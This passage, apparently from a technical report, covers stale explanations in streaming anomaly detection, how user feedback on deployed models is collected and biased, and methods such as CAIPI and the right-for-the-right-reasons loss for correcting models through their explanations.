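$$|s_t - \mu_{t-1}| > k\,\hat\sigma_{t-1}$$

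with $k$ set to 2.5 for temperature and 3 for power. It also does so when the sensor readings change unusually fast, or when the explanation on the screen is 60 readings old, which is ten minutes at one reading every ten seconds. At all other times, it shows the previous explanation with a label identifying it as reused.

On 48 hours of simulated data, the system computed new explanations for 8.1% of temperature readings and 4.6% of power readings. In a shorter speed test, the average time per reading fell from 62.6 to 9.8 milliseconds. The time saved matters mainly to operators with hundreds of streams. If readings arrive ten seconds apart, one processor of the type tested could compute a new explanation for every reading from about 160 streams, not counting the model's own computations.

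The savings can leave some faults without a new explanation. In the last part of the simulated data, 12 of the 13 faults received one while they were happening. On real data from three servers, every fault did. On another public dataset, only 75% did, compared with 53% when explanations were refreshed equally often at regular intervals. New explanations also aren't necessarily faithful. In a test on 50 temperature readings, the system's attribution method did worse than three of the four alternatives.

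Rajkumar and colleagues did not test the display with engineers, and one feature especially needs such a test. When the software reuses a temperature explanation, it shrinks the values by 3% at each reading, so after ten minutes they are at 16% of their original size. An engineer who overlooks the label could easily think the shrinking bars mean that the fault is fading. Printing the time of the calculation next to the chart would be clearer.

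The bank's explanations go out of date more slowly but in the same way. If an applicant corrects an income figure and the bank recalculates only the score, the loan officer will see a new score next to the reasons for the old one. The software should store each explanation with the input values and model version that produced it, and hide the explanation as soon as either changes.

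## How user feedback is collected and how reliable it is

A loan officer may notice a strange score months before any default appears in the bank's records. The observation can help the model's owner only if the owner can find the prediction that prompted it. The owner also has to allow for users who noticed a problem but didn't report it.

### What a feedback record contains

MLflow's *Feedback Collection* describes a typical feedback record, which holds the ID of a trace (the log of one request and the model's response), the name of the quality being judged, a value, a written reason, the source and optional metadata. The source can be a person, code or a language model acting as a judge. When an expert overrides an automated judgement, MLflow marks the original as invalid but keeps it, so the owner can count how often the automated judge was wrong.

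The trace ID links a user's comment to the record of the model's answer. In the sample code in Microsoft's *Collect user feedback*, the application receives the ID with the answer and returns it with the user's rating and comment. If the bank built its scoring screen this way, an officer who clicked "this looks wrong" would send the owner the ID. The owner could then use it to look up the inputs, the model version and the SHAP values shown on the screen, if the bank had stored them. Without the ID, the owner would have to search thousands of applications for the one the officer meant.

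A sample record in Microsoft's *Label during development* includes a model version, but this appears to be the version of the language model that gave the rating. The owner also needs the version of the model being rated.

### A feedback component for factories

*Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) presents a design for a complete system around such links. MLOps is the work of releasing and running machine-learning models. The system serves industries such as mining, electronics and paper. In a pulp mill, for example, the model recommends an action and the operator accepts or rejects it.

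The feedback component shows the operator the prediction and its explanation, collects comments and labels, and writes them to the data store that supplies the training data. New labels can then trigger retraining. The monitoring component can alert people when more feedback is needed.

Faubel and colleagues require the system to link every annotation to its data sample, version every trained model and record which data trained it. The system must also keep the explanations it generated for each combination of data and model. These links let an engineer trace a rejected recommendation to the model version and explanation behind it. Faubel and colleagues use "must" for the other requirements but only "should" for linking a prediction to its input data. That seems a mistake, because an engineer who can't find the inputs can't reproduce the prediction.

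The interface should show reviewers the hardest cases first, such as uncertain predictions, to make good use of their time. The error rate among these cases will be much higher than the model's overall rate, so the owner shouldn't put it on the performance panel.

Much of this was still a plan in 2023. The version that the University of Hildesheim released had a prototype feedback component that took no feedback on explanations, so an operator who agreed with a prediction but not with the reason for it couldn't correct the explanation. A project team in electronics had a working screen for labelling images and correcting predictions, but no automated retraining, alerts or data monitoring.

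### Ratings and written complaints

A rating is a thumbs up or down, a number of stars, or a yes-or-no answer, and the owner usually sees ratings as an average on a chart. How useful a rating is for diagnosing problems depends on what the software stores with it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, collects ratings through several channels, which differ in what they store. The table combines Anthropic's *Data usage*, which covers its coding assistant Claude Code, with the rules for thumbs ratings on Anthropic's privacy site.

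| Channel | What Anthropic stores | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code session survey | The rating only | Not stated |
| Optional sharing after the survey | The conversation and the raw session log | Up to 6 months |
| Claude Code's feedback command | The full conversation, including code | 5 years |
| Thumbs up or down | The entire related conversation | Up to 5 years |

The survey can reveal that satisfaction fell on a certain day, but it gives engineers no conversation to examine.

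Written complaints contain more detail and can expose faults that the owner's tests don't detect. In August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the reports to three bugs in the software that runs the models. One bug, which began on 5 August, initially sent 0.8% of one model's requests to wrongly configured servers. The share grew after a routine change on 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the problem, and its engineers had no clear way to connect the complaints to recent changes.

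Linking each rating to the configuration of the server that produced the answer can reveal a fault that is hard to see in the total. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of normal answers and 20% of misrouted ones. If 80 of 10,000 answers are misrouted, those 80 receive 16 thumbs-down and the rest receive about 99. The owner sees a total of 115 instead of the expected 100, a difference that could be due to chance. When the ratings are grouped by server configuration, the owner sees a rate of 20% on one group of servers and 1% on the others.

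Claude Code had similar trouble in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes released on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the faults through internal use and tests. It says users made the fixes possible by sending reports through the feedback command or posting reproducible examples online.

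In one of the three changes, Anthropic deliberately made the model think less by default. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which seemed a good tradeoff until users complained and Anthropic reversed the change. Whether the shorter waits were worth the lower intelligence depended on what users preferred, so no bug report or drift alarm could have settled it.

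People also stop complaining if they think nobody is listening. Fortune (2026) reports that some Claude Code users cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response. With little effort, the owner can send a short reply confirming that they have received the report and are investigating.

### Corrected labels, overrides and implicit signs

A user who corrects a label replaces the model's answer with their own. The record should keep both answers, the person's role and the evidence for the change. An expert's correction to the label on a picture of a faulty circuit board may be as good as a ground-truth label. A loan officer who changes "high risk" to "low risk" is making another prediction, so the owner should store it separately from the repayment outcome. Faubel and colleagues also want users to be able to mark data as bad so that other components don't use it. If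 the drift monitor is one of those components, it could miss a broken feed when users mark all of the feed's records as bad.

An override is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. The software can log the recommendation, the explanation displayed and the final decision without asking the user anything, so the record of overrides doesn't depend on who chooses to fill in a form. If officers override 4% of scores overall but 15% of those for self-employed applicants under the newest version, that is a good reason to examine the group, even if no officer has complained.

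The reason for an override is harder to obtain than the override itself. A mill operator may reject a correct recommendation because the machine is about to stop for maintenance, so a short list of reasons to choose from on the screen is useful. Acceptance is even weaker evidence of whether a recommendation was correct, since people often follow wrong advice.

Implicit feedback comes from what users do as they work, such as rephrasing a question, correcting an answer or abandoning a task. The log already contains these actions, along with the model version if the owner records it. A person or, more often, another language model has to interpret them before the owner sees them as counts or examples. An abandoned chat is especially ambiguous, because the user may have given up or found the answer.

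### Response bias

Only 1–3% of users give ratings, according to an estimate cited in *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). These users often have extreme opinions, which can bias the ratings very heavily.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 5% are bad. Each bad answer leaves a dissatisfied user, and 20% of dissatisfied users give feedback, compared with 1% of satisfied ones. The owner receives 100 negative responses (20% of 500) and 95 positive ones (1% of 9,500). So about 51% of the feedback is negative, although 95% of the answers were good.

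If the owner then makes the thumbs-up button bigger and 2% of satisfied users respond, the positive responses rise to 190 while the negative ones stay at 100. The negative share falls to 34%, even though the quality of the answers hasn't changed.

If $b$ is the share of bad answers, and $r_d$ and $r_s$ are the response rates of dissatisfied and satisfied users, then

$$\frac{\text{negative responses}}{\text{positive responses}} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{r_d}{r_s}$$

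An owner who didn't know about the change in $r_s$ would calculate from the new figures that only 2.6% of answers were bad, and might conclude that the latest version had halved the errors. Charting negative responses per 10,000 answers would have avoided this mistake, since that number stayed at 100. Such a chart would not help if dissatisfied users became more or less willing to respond.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, mention a real deployment in which correcting the ratings raised the quality estimate from 34% to 83%. Their method groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic and weights the topics by their share of all conversations, so that a topic that attracts many complaints does not dominate the average. Weighting alone cannot correct the bias in the chatbot example, where dissatisfied users respond more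 often within the same topic, so the full method also models response rates.

A test of the method on a public dataset treated GPT-4 scores as the true quality and simulated which users would respond. As the simulated bias grew from 1:1 to 30:1, the plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Versions of the method without prior knowledge of response rates were still off by 22 to 33 points. With a rough prior, the error fell to 4 to 13 points.

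The prior is difficult to obtain. Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can estimate it from the feedback channel, using how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them, but those counts depend on both answer quality and users' willingness to respond. For example, 100 negative and 95 positive responses fit a model with 5% bad answers if users are 20 times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, and fit a model with 51% bad answers equally well if users are as likely to rate one as the other.

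Reviewing a random sample of answers gives a more reliable estimate of the failure rate than user ratings do. If reviewers assess 300 randomly chosen answers and find that 5% are bad, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. The model's owner can then use the ratings to find examples of failure, a task they suit better.

### Feedback inside conversations

Conversations contain far more feedback than rating buttons collect. Wang and colleagues used 88,920 chats in which GPT-4 had labelled signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. About 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction.

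*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two large public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats, and LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models. The researchers annotated 109 conversations turn by turn for praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for missing information. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards.

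Praise was a poor guide to quality. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for answering harmful requests it should have refused.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could help improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations with negative feedback from each collection and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write better answers, using either the original request alone or both the request and the complaint. They trained two small models on these answers and tested them on MTBench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from WildBench.

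| Trained model and source of chats | MTBench, without → with complaint | WildBench, without → with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the user's complaint in training improved results on MTBench in three of four cases and worsened them on WildBench in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely.

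Noise in the data may also have contributed. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find the complaints. On their annotated conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback, and it missed nearly two-thirds of the actual feedback. A current model would probably do better.

Wang and colleagues trained models on user complaints, teaching them to prefer a new answer written in response to the complaint over the answer the user had disliked. This raised WildBench scores from 48.7 to 51.7 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 55.1 to 58.3 for one with 14 billion.

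### What users notice that models miss

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) disputes the pessimistic reading of Liu's results. It argues that feedback does improve answers and that automated judges fail to detect the improvement.

Researchers took good answers to 500 difficult questions and made four flawed versions of each, using a different kind of error each time, such as deleting a crucial step or reversing a condition in a piece of code. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then tried to improve the 2,000 flawed answers, with and without feedback that explained the fix. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints. The table gives the share of problems fixed, and its ranges reflect two slightly different sets of figures in the paper.

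| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 43–49% | 78–81% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

Telling the model only that its answer was wrong, which is about what a thumbs-down conveys, produced roughly a third of the gain from a full correction.

The researchers then took the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer was better. When the large model had written the answers, Gemini chose the fixed one in 55% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real complaints. An owner who relies on a language model to judge whether feedback is useful may therefore discard good corrections.

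The result on planted errors is convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. The evidence from real complaints is weaker. The automated check tested whether the new answer addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read it, and its verdicts agreed poorly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The title is also too strong, since the large model fixed 86% of the planted errors without help. The study involved no training, so it doesn't show that Liu's models would have looked better under a fairer judge.

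The study also suggests that many complaints may be unsuitable for training because they reflect only one person's wishes. The researchers first used a model to filter out such feedback, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, and only 48% of the real feedback passed.

### When a user's verdict is worth trusting

Users' feedback can also be wrong or merely polite. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small language models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, that learn from users' reactions without supervision. The models attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Kongsilp ran 127 simulations, most lasting between 14 days and a year.

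Most runs took place in a simulated online shop, where an untrained model scored about 13 out of 100. Models that learned from true outcomes reached about 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that evaluated their own outputs reached 55 in a week but had dropped to 27 by day 14.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to judge the users' reactions. One version counted polite farewells as approval, so it gave the highest possible satisfaction score to a simulated shopper who left empty-handed but gave warm thanks for the effort. Three of five runs collapsed after learning from between one and three such failures on the first night.

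The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and farewells that it misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but it also cut the share of real approvals that it recognised from 70% to 59%. On day 14, four of five runs were at 53 to 60, close to the 63 reached by models trained on true outcomes. By day 60 the four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp could not explain the decline.

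The same judge did much worse in a customer-service test, where customers could not see whether the agent had changed the right record in the database. Customers sincerely thanked the agent even when it had failed, and the judge interpreted their thanks correctly, so 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days of training on this feedback. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so incorrect feedback may explain only part of the fall.

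All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers' behaviour, so the percentages may not carry over to real people. But the customer-service result arises because users' reactions can't reflect information they don't have, and this applies equally to the bank. On the day of the decision, a loan officer doesn't know whether the applicant will repay, so the officer's approval of a score isn't reliable evidence of repayment. The officer can tell whether the recorded income matches the payslip, or whether the explanation cites a debt that the applicant has already paid off, so those are the questions worth putting on the screen.

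### Privacy

The details that make feedback useful also make it sensitive. A complaint about a loan score may include income, debts and an illness that explains a missed payment. A Claude Code report may contain a company's source code. When users agree to share a session after the survey, Anthropic removes recognisable access keys and tokens for its own and other services but uploads the code unchanged.

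Strict privacy rules can slow repairs. During the 2025 incident, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. The rules can also change. In August 2025, Anthropic kept Claude Code feedback transcripts for only 30 days and promised not to train generative models on them. It now keeps transcripts sent through the feedback command for five years and may use them to improve its products and services.

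Privacy settings also affect which customers send feedback. In Claude Code, the feedback command is off by default for customers who access the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. An owner who compares complaint counts across customers has to account for these settings, or the customers with the strictest ones will seem the most satisfied.

A sensible compromise for the bank is to store the comment with a trace ID and keep the applicant's data in a separate system with tighter access. If the bank erases the link between the two after six months, it can never compare the officer's comment with the repayment outcome, which isn't known for two years.

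### People without a channel

Faubel and colleagues designed their system for engineers, data scientists, domain experts and machine operators. In a paper mill, these groups include nearly everyone who deals with the model. A bank that copied the design would leave out the applicants, who know best whether their data are correct.

The gap is worst for rejected applicants, because wrong rejections don't show up in the repayment records either. Faubel and colleagues note that EU data protection law makes meaningful explanations important when a system makes automated decisions about people. But an explanation alone doesn't give applicants a way to respond.

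A bank could collect feedback from rejected applicants, starting with the rejection letter. The letter would list the main data behind the decision and give a reference number tied to the stored prediction, so the applicant could dispute a wrong income figure without knowing anything about the model. Someone with the authority to change the decision would review the case, and the bank would log the result by model version and applicant group. The grouping is necessary because each applicant sees only one decision and can't tell if, for example, self-employed people have started to receive worse scores.

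Appeals are also subject to response bias. If the model wrongly rejects 200 people and 3% of them appeal, the bank receives six appeals, probably from the people with the most time and confidence. The bank should also have staff review a random sample of all rejections every month, disputed or not.

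## Correcting a model through its explanations

A loan officer may agree with a model's score but object to the reason shown for it. This objection is an explanation correction, which is feedback that the model used the wrong reason, even if its answer was right. Users cannot express it through ratings or corrected labels, and the factory prototype that Faubel and colleagues built had no way to receive it. Since 2017, researchers have developed several methods for training models on such corrections.

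### Why a correct label cannot remove a wrong reason

Training changes a model when its predictions differ from the labels. If the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason, its prediction already almost matches the label, so another correct label leaves the wrong reason in place.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) illustrates the danger with a hospital model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The model estimated pneumonia patients' risk of readmission and had learned that asthma lowered it. Patients with both conditions are actually in greater danger, but they had done well in the records because hospitals gave them better care from the start. The labels recorded those outcomes accurately, so a doctor who checked them would have found nothing to correct.

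The same paper illustrates the problem with an artificial dataset of images, each with 25 coloured pixels. In the first class, the four corners have the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle all differ. In the second class, neither is true. The two rules always agree, so no number of labels can show which one the owner wants the model to use. Ross and colleagues' network learned the corner rule every time they trained it.

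### The correction loop

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a procedure called explanatory interactive learning. It repeats four steps:

1. The software chooses a case, usually one about which the model is uncertain.
2. It shows a person the model's prediction and an explanation of it.
3. The person corrects the label or the explanation, if either needs it.
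4. The software adds the answer to the training data and retrains the model.

The loop ends when the model is good enough or the budget for questions runs out. What the person does in the third step depends on the case:

- **Right for the right reasons.** The person does nothing.
- **Wrong.** The person supplies the correct label. Teso and Kersting assume that the explanation is wrong too, but don't ask for a correction.
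- **Right for the wrong reasons.** The person marks the inputs that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant.

An earlier system, EluciDebug, let people correct an email sorter directly. It showed which words pointed to a work email or a personal one, and users could raise or lower each word's weight (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022, *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*). This was possible because the sorter was a simple model with a separate weight for each word. A neural network has no single weight for "meeting" that a user could turn down, so later methods convert the correction into something the network can train on.

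### Counterexamples and penalties

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, turns each correction into counterexamples. The software copies the case, keeps its label and changes only the input that the person marked as irrelevant. The new value may be random or come from another case with the same label. If the person marks two inputs and the software makes three copies for each, the training data grow by six cases. The method works with any type of model, including the boosted trees that banks often use.

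Ross and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Their "right for the right reasons" loss has three terms:

$$L=L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{weights}}$$

The first term is the usual one for classifiers:

$$L_{\text{answers}}=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log p_{nk}$$

For case $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$. The term is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability.

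The second term contains the corrections:

$$L_{\text{reasons}}=\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\Bigl(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_{nk}\Bigr)^2$$

$A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person marked input $d$ as irrelevant for case $n$, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log-probabilities change when the input's value $x_{nd}$ changes slightly. This term therefore reduces the model's sensitivity to marked inputs without penalizing its sensitivity to the others. The third term, $L_{\text{weights}}=\sum_i\theta_i^2$, keeps the model's weights $\theta_i$ small, a common precaution against overfitting.

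The number $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty. Owners usually choose such settings by accuracy on validation data. Here, that method would favour a weak penalty, because the validation data probably contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large.

With only two classes, corrections to borderline cases have almost no effect under this formula. If $p$ is the predicted probability of default, the derivative equals $(1-2p)$ times the slope of the log-odds, so it is zero at $p=0.5$ however much the model relies on the marked input. The loop usually selects borderline cases, so a bank that uses this loss should also ask for corrections to confident predictions. Those are worth checking anyway, because a model that relies on a reliable-looking shortcut tends to be confident.

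Neither method is necessary if an input is irrelevant for everyone, since the owner can delete it. Corrections are useful when the irrelevant part changes from case to case, like the background of a photograph. However, they can only mark something as irrelevant. Marking asthma as irrelevant would stop the hospital model from treating it as protective, but the model would still underestimate the danger to patients with asthma. Ross and colleagues leave correcting the direction of an effect to future work.

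### One correction, step by step

Suppose the bank's staff used to enter an application on a paper form whenever the applicant had missed payments in the past. In the training data, the inputs "missed payments" ($m$) and "paper form" ($q$) are therefore always both 1 or both 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that everyone with missed payments defaulted and nobody else did, and that the score is a weighted sum:

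$$\text{score}=w_m m+w_q q$$

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these data perfectly. Suppose training produced $w_m=0.2$ and $w_q=0.8$. An applicant with missed payments and a paper form gets the correct score of 1.0, and the explanation attributes 0.8 of it to the form. The officer confirms the label and marks the form as irrelevant.

The label alone changes nothing, because the error is already zero. CAIPI adds a copy of the applicant that keeps the missed payments and the label but removes the paper form. The current model scores this copy 0.2, an error of 0.8. After retraining, $w_m$ must be 1 to fit the copy, and $w_q$ must then be 0 to fit the original.

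The penalty leads to the same weights. With squared error as the first term, training minimises

$$(w_m+w_q-1)^2+\lambda_1 w_q^2$$

because the score's sensitivity to the form is simply $w_q$. The smallest possible value is zero, at $w_m=1$ and $w_q=0$.

The correction matters when the bank abolishes paper forms, because the old model would then give applicants with missed payments a score of 0.2, while the corrected model would give them 1.0.

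### Early experiments

The first tests used small networks and artificial shortcuts. Ross and colleagues put a grey square in a corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of grey revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test. After the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to roughly the 96% that the same network achieved on images without squares.

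Teso and Kersting did the same with pictures of clothing. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample for each training image and 85% with three. Their annotators were simulated and never made a mistake, so these figures show what perfect corrections can achieve.

The number of corrections matters if loan officers have to make them. On the coloured-pixel images, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, to make the network switch rules. Fifty were enough when every training step included them. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues compared six methods in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) and found that a few dozen corrections were enough for the penalty, while counterexamples needed considerably more. Most of the methods also worked on a network that had already learned the shortcut, which is the situation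 an owner faces when correcting a deployed model.

Ross and colleagues also suggested a procedure for owners who don't know which reason is right. The software trains one model, marks the inputs that model relied on most as irrelevant, and trains the next model to avoid relying on them. Experts then compare several models that are about equally accurate for different reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already ignored the squares, although nobody had pointed them out.

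### Sick leaves and their background

The best-known application is in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, where Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaf samples from those infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. The samples lay on agar, a nutrient gel. One network used ordinary colour images, and another used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths of light.

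The hyperspectral network reached 99% accuracy, which the researchers found suspicious for such a difficult task. They examined its explanations with Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influenced a network's output. For infected samples, the network relied on the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, so this shortcut worked in the laboratory, but it would be useless in a field.

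A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers marked everything outside the leaf tissue as irrelevant and retrained the networks with a version of Ross's penalty applied to the Grad-CAM explanations. Every test image contained the shortcut, so they also made two test sets by replacing the background with an average colour.

| Network and test images | Before correction | After correction |
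|---|---|---|
| Colour, original images | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original images | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by its average | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the whole image's average | 50% | 82% |

The figures average the accuracy on healthy and infected samples, so 50% is no better than chance. The last row is good evidence that the correction changed what the network does. The remaining gap between 95% and 82% is harder to interpret, because the corrected network may still use the background a little, or the artificial backgrounds may disrupt its predictions.

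The correction failed for the colour network, which kept using the background under every setting the researchers tried. They suggest that colour images contain too little information about the leaf for the network to do without the agar.

A successful correction can look like a failure on a dashboard. Accuracy on the original images fell by four points because the shortcut works on those images. A bank that tests a corrected model only on data from the paper-form years would see a similar drop and might reject the better model. It should also test the model on applications where the shortcut and the real cause lead to different predictions, even if it has to construct them.

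### Clean explanations and unchanged models

The penalty acts on the same kind of explanation that the owner later uses to check the result, so a model can learn to produce clean explanations while its decisions stay much the same. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly three explanation methods highlighted a known shortcut before and after correction. They used the digits with grey squares and skin images with coloured patches next to some lesions.

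| Images and correction | Test accuracy | Shortcut in input gradients | Shortcut in Grad-CAM | Shortcut in LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, none | 78.9% | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Digits, penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Digits, penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Skin, none | 88.4% | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Skin, penalty on Grad-CAM | 88.4% | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |

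In each corrected row, the shortcut almost disappears from the explanations the penalty targeted but remains visible in the others. On the digits, the accuracy shows that the model had improved, so the remaining highlights in LIME are probably misleading. On the skin images, accuracy did not change. Friedrich and colleagues count the cleaner explanations as a success, but an owner who saw only the Grad-CAM charts could not tell whether the model had stopped using the patches.

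A model can also replace one wrong reason with another. Suppose the bank's data include a third input, "entered by the collections desk", which always has the same value as "paper form". After the officer's correction, the form has zero weight, but its former weight can move to the collections desk input instead of to missed payments. Both methods permit this because nobody marked that input. Friedrich and colleagues saw something similar in the skin images. After they corrected for the patches, the explanations highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, which nobody had suspected. The discovery was useful, but it meant that the first correction was incomplete.

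Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel's *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026) more directly compares how correction affects a model's explanations with how it affects its behaviour. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a background that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then trained networks with penalties on the explanations or with altered training images, and tested the networks on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the class.

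| Type of correction | Largest average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalty on explanations | 1.6 points |
| Altered training images | 4.8 points |

The penalties raised the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, so they improved how the explanations looked far more than they improved the decisions. The best method trained the network on additional copies of the images that showed only the clothing. It worked well against squares and backgrounds but poorly against the colour cast, which can't be cut away because it also covers the clothing. Gains were also small wherever the shortcut was weak. Even these modest figures may be too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on shortcut-free test images, which an owner who doesn't yet know the shortcut wouldn't have.

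Altering the training data does not guarantee success either. In February 2026, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues tested CAIPI, Ross's penalty and a combination of the two on 1,830 photographs labelled as showing a man or a woman (*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*). They simulated feedback with outlines of the people, treating everything outside the outlines as irrelevant.

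CAIPI with five counterexamples for each confidently classified image raised the overlap between explanation and person from 0.32 to 0.50 (1 is a perfect match) but lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 66.1%. The best accuracy under any setting was 75.4%, or about two more images classified correctly in a test set of 257. The outlines of people also included clothing, so a network that relied on skirts and ties would still have scored well on overlap. For the penalty, confidently classified images gave better results than uncertain ones in both comparisons, perhaps partly because of the weakness at $p=0.5$.

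Some researchers no longer rely on attribution maps for corrections. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the model's answer, to find the shortcut and to create the extra training images. A reviewer then judges a change that has been shown to affect the model, which avoids one source of error.

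Clean explanations can also lead people to trust a model more than they should. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same series of predictions without explanations and with different kinds of explanations. Without explanations, 35% believed that the system had learned the correct rule. With explanations that came to match the correct rule, 65% did. If a penalty improves only the explanations, loan officers may become more confident in a model that is as unreliable as before. The bank should therefore check a correction by changing the marked input in real records and measuring how much the scores change.

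### Editing the data instead of the reasons

Experts can also correct a model by changing its training data. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) presents a system that lets them do this without programming. A dashboard shows how a diabetes model works and what its training data look like. On a second page, health workers can remove an input, restrict its range or let the software repair common faults in the data, such as outliers or too few diabetic patients. The software then retrains the model and updates the charts.

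In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 health workers 15 minutes to raise a model's accuracy above its initial 80%. Each person saw one of three dashboards. The data came from 768 women and had faults that a health worker could recognise, including many measurements recorded as zero.

| Dashboard | People who improved the model | Manual edits that helped | Automatic repairs that helped |
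|---|---|---|---|
| Charts of the training data | 59% | 64% | 43% |
| SHAP importances and decision rules | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 89% | 75% | 59% |

The shares of people in the first two rows are approximate, because they fit the published group sizes only if those sizes are swapped. The pattern is still useful for designing explanation dashboards. The attribution charts were the least useful on their own. In interviews with 30 other health workers, 16 said that charts about the model alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on. They already had views about which measurements matter for diabetes, and they couldn't see from a ranking what was wrong with the data.

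The advantage of the combined dashboard may be smaller than it looks. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who did not finish. Only 18 remained in the combined group, compared with 25 and 27 in the others, and this group also reported the heaviest workload. If the three groups began at about the same size, about 40% of the combined group did not finish, and those who did may have been the most capable.

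A later study, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025), compared manual editing with automatic repair among 74 health workers. Of those who edited by hand, 84% improved the model, compared with 67% of those who could only approve automatic repairs. Manual editing took more clicks, and trust in the system did not differ between the groups.

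In all these studies, any rise in accuracy counted as an improvement. Participants could retrain as often as they liked and see the accuracy after each attempt, so some of the gains were probably luck. An expert can also raise the measured accuracy by removing difficult cases. If a loan officer excluded self-employed applicants from both the training and the test data, the measured accuracy might rise while the model became worse for them. The bank should test every version on the same data, which the officers can't edit.

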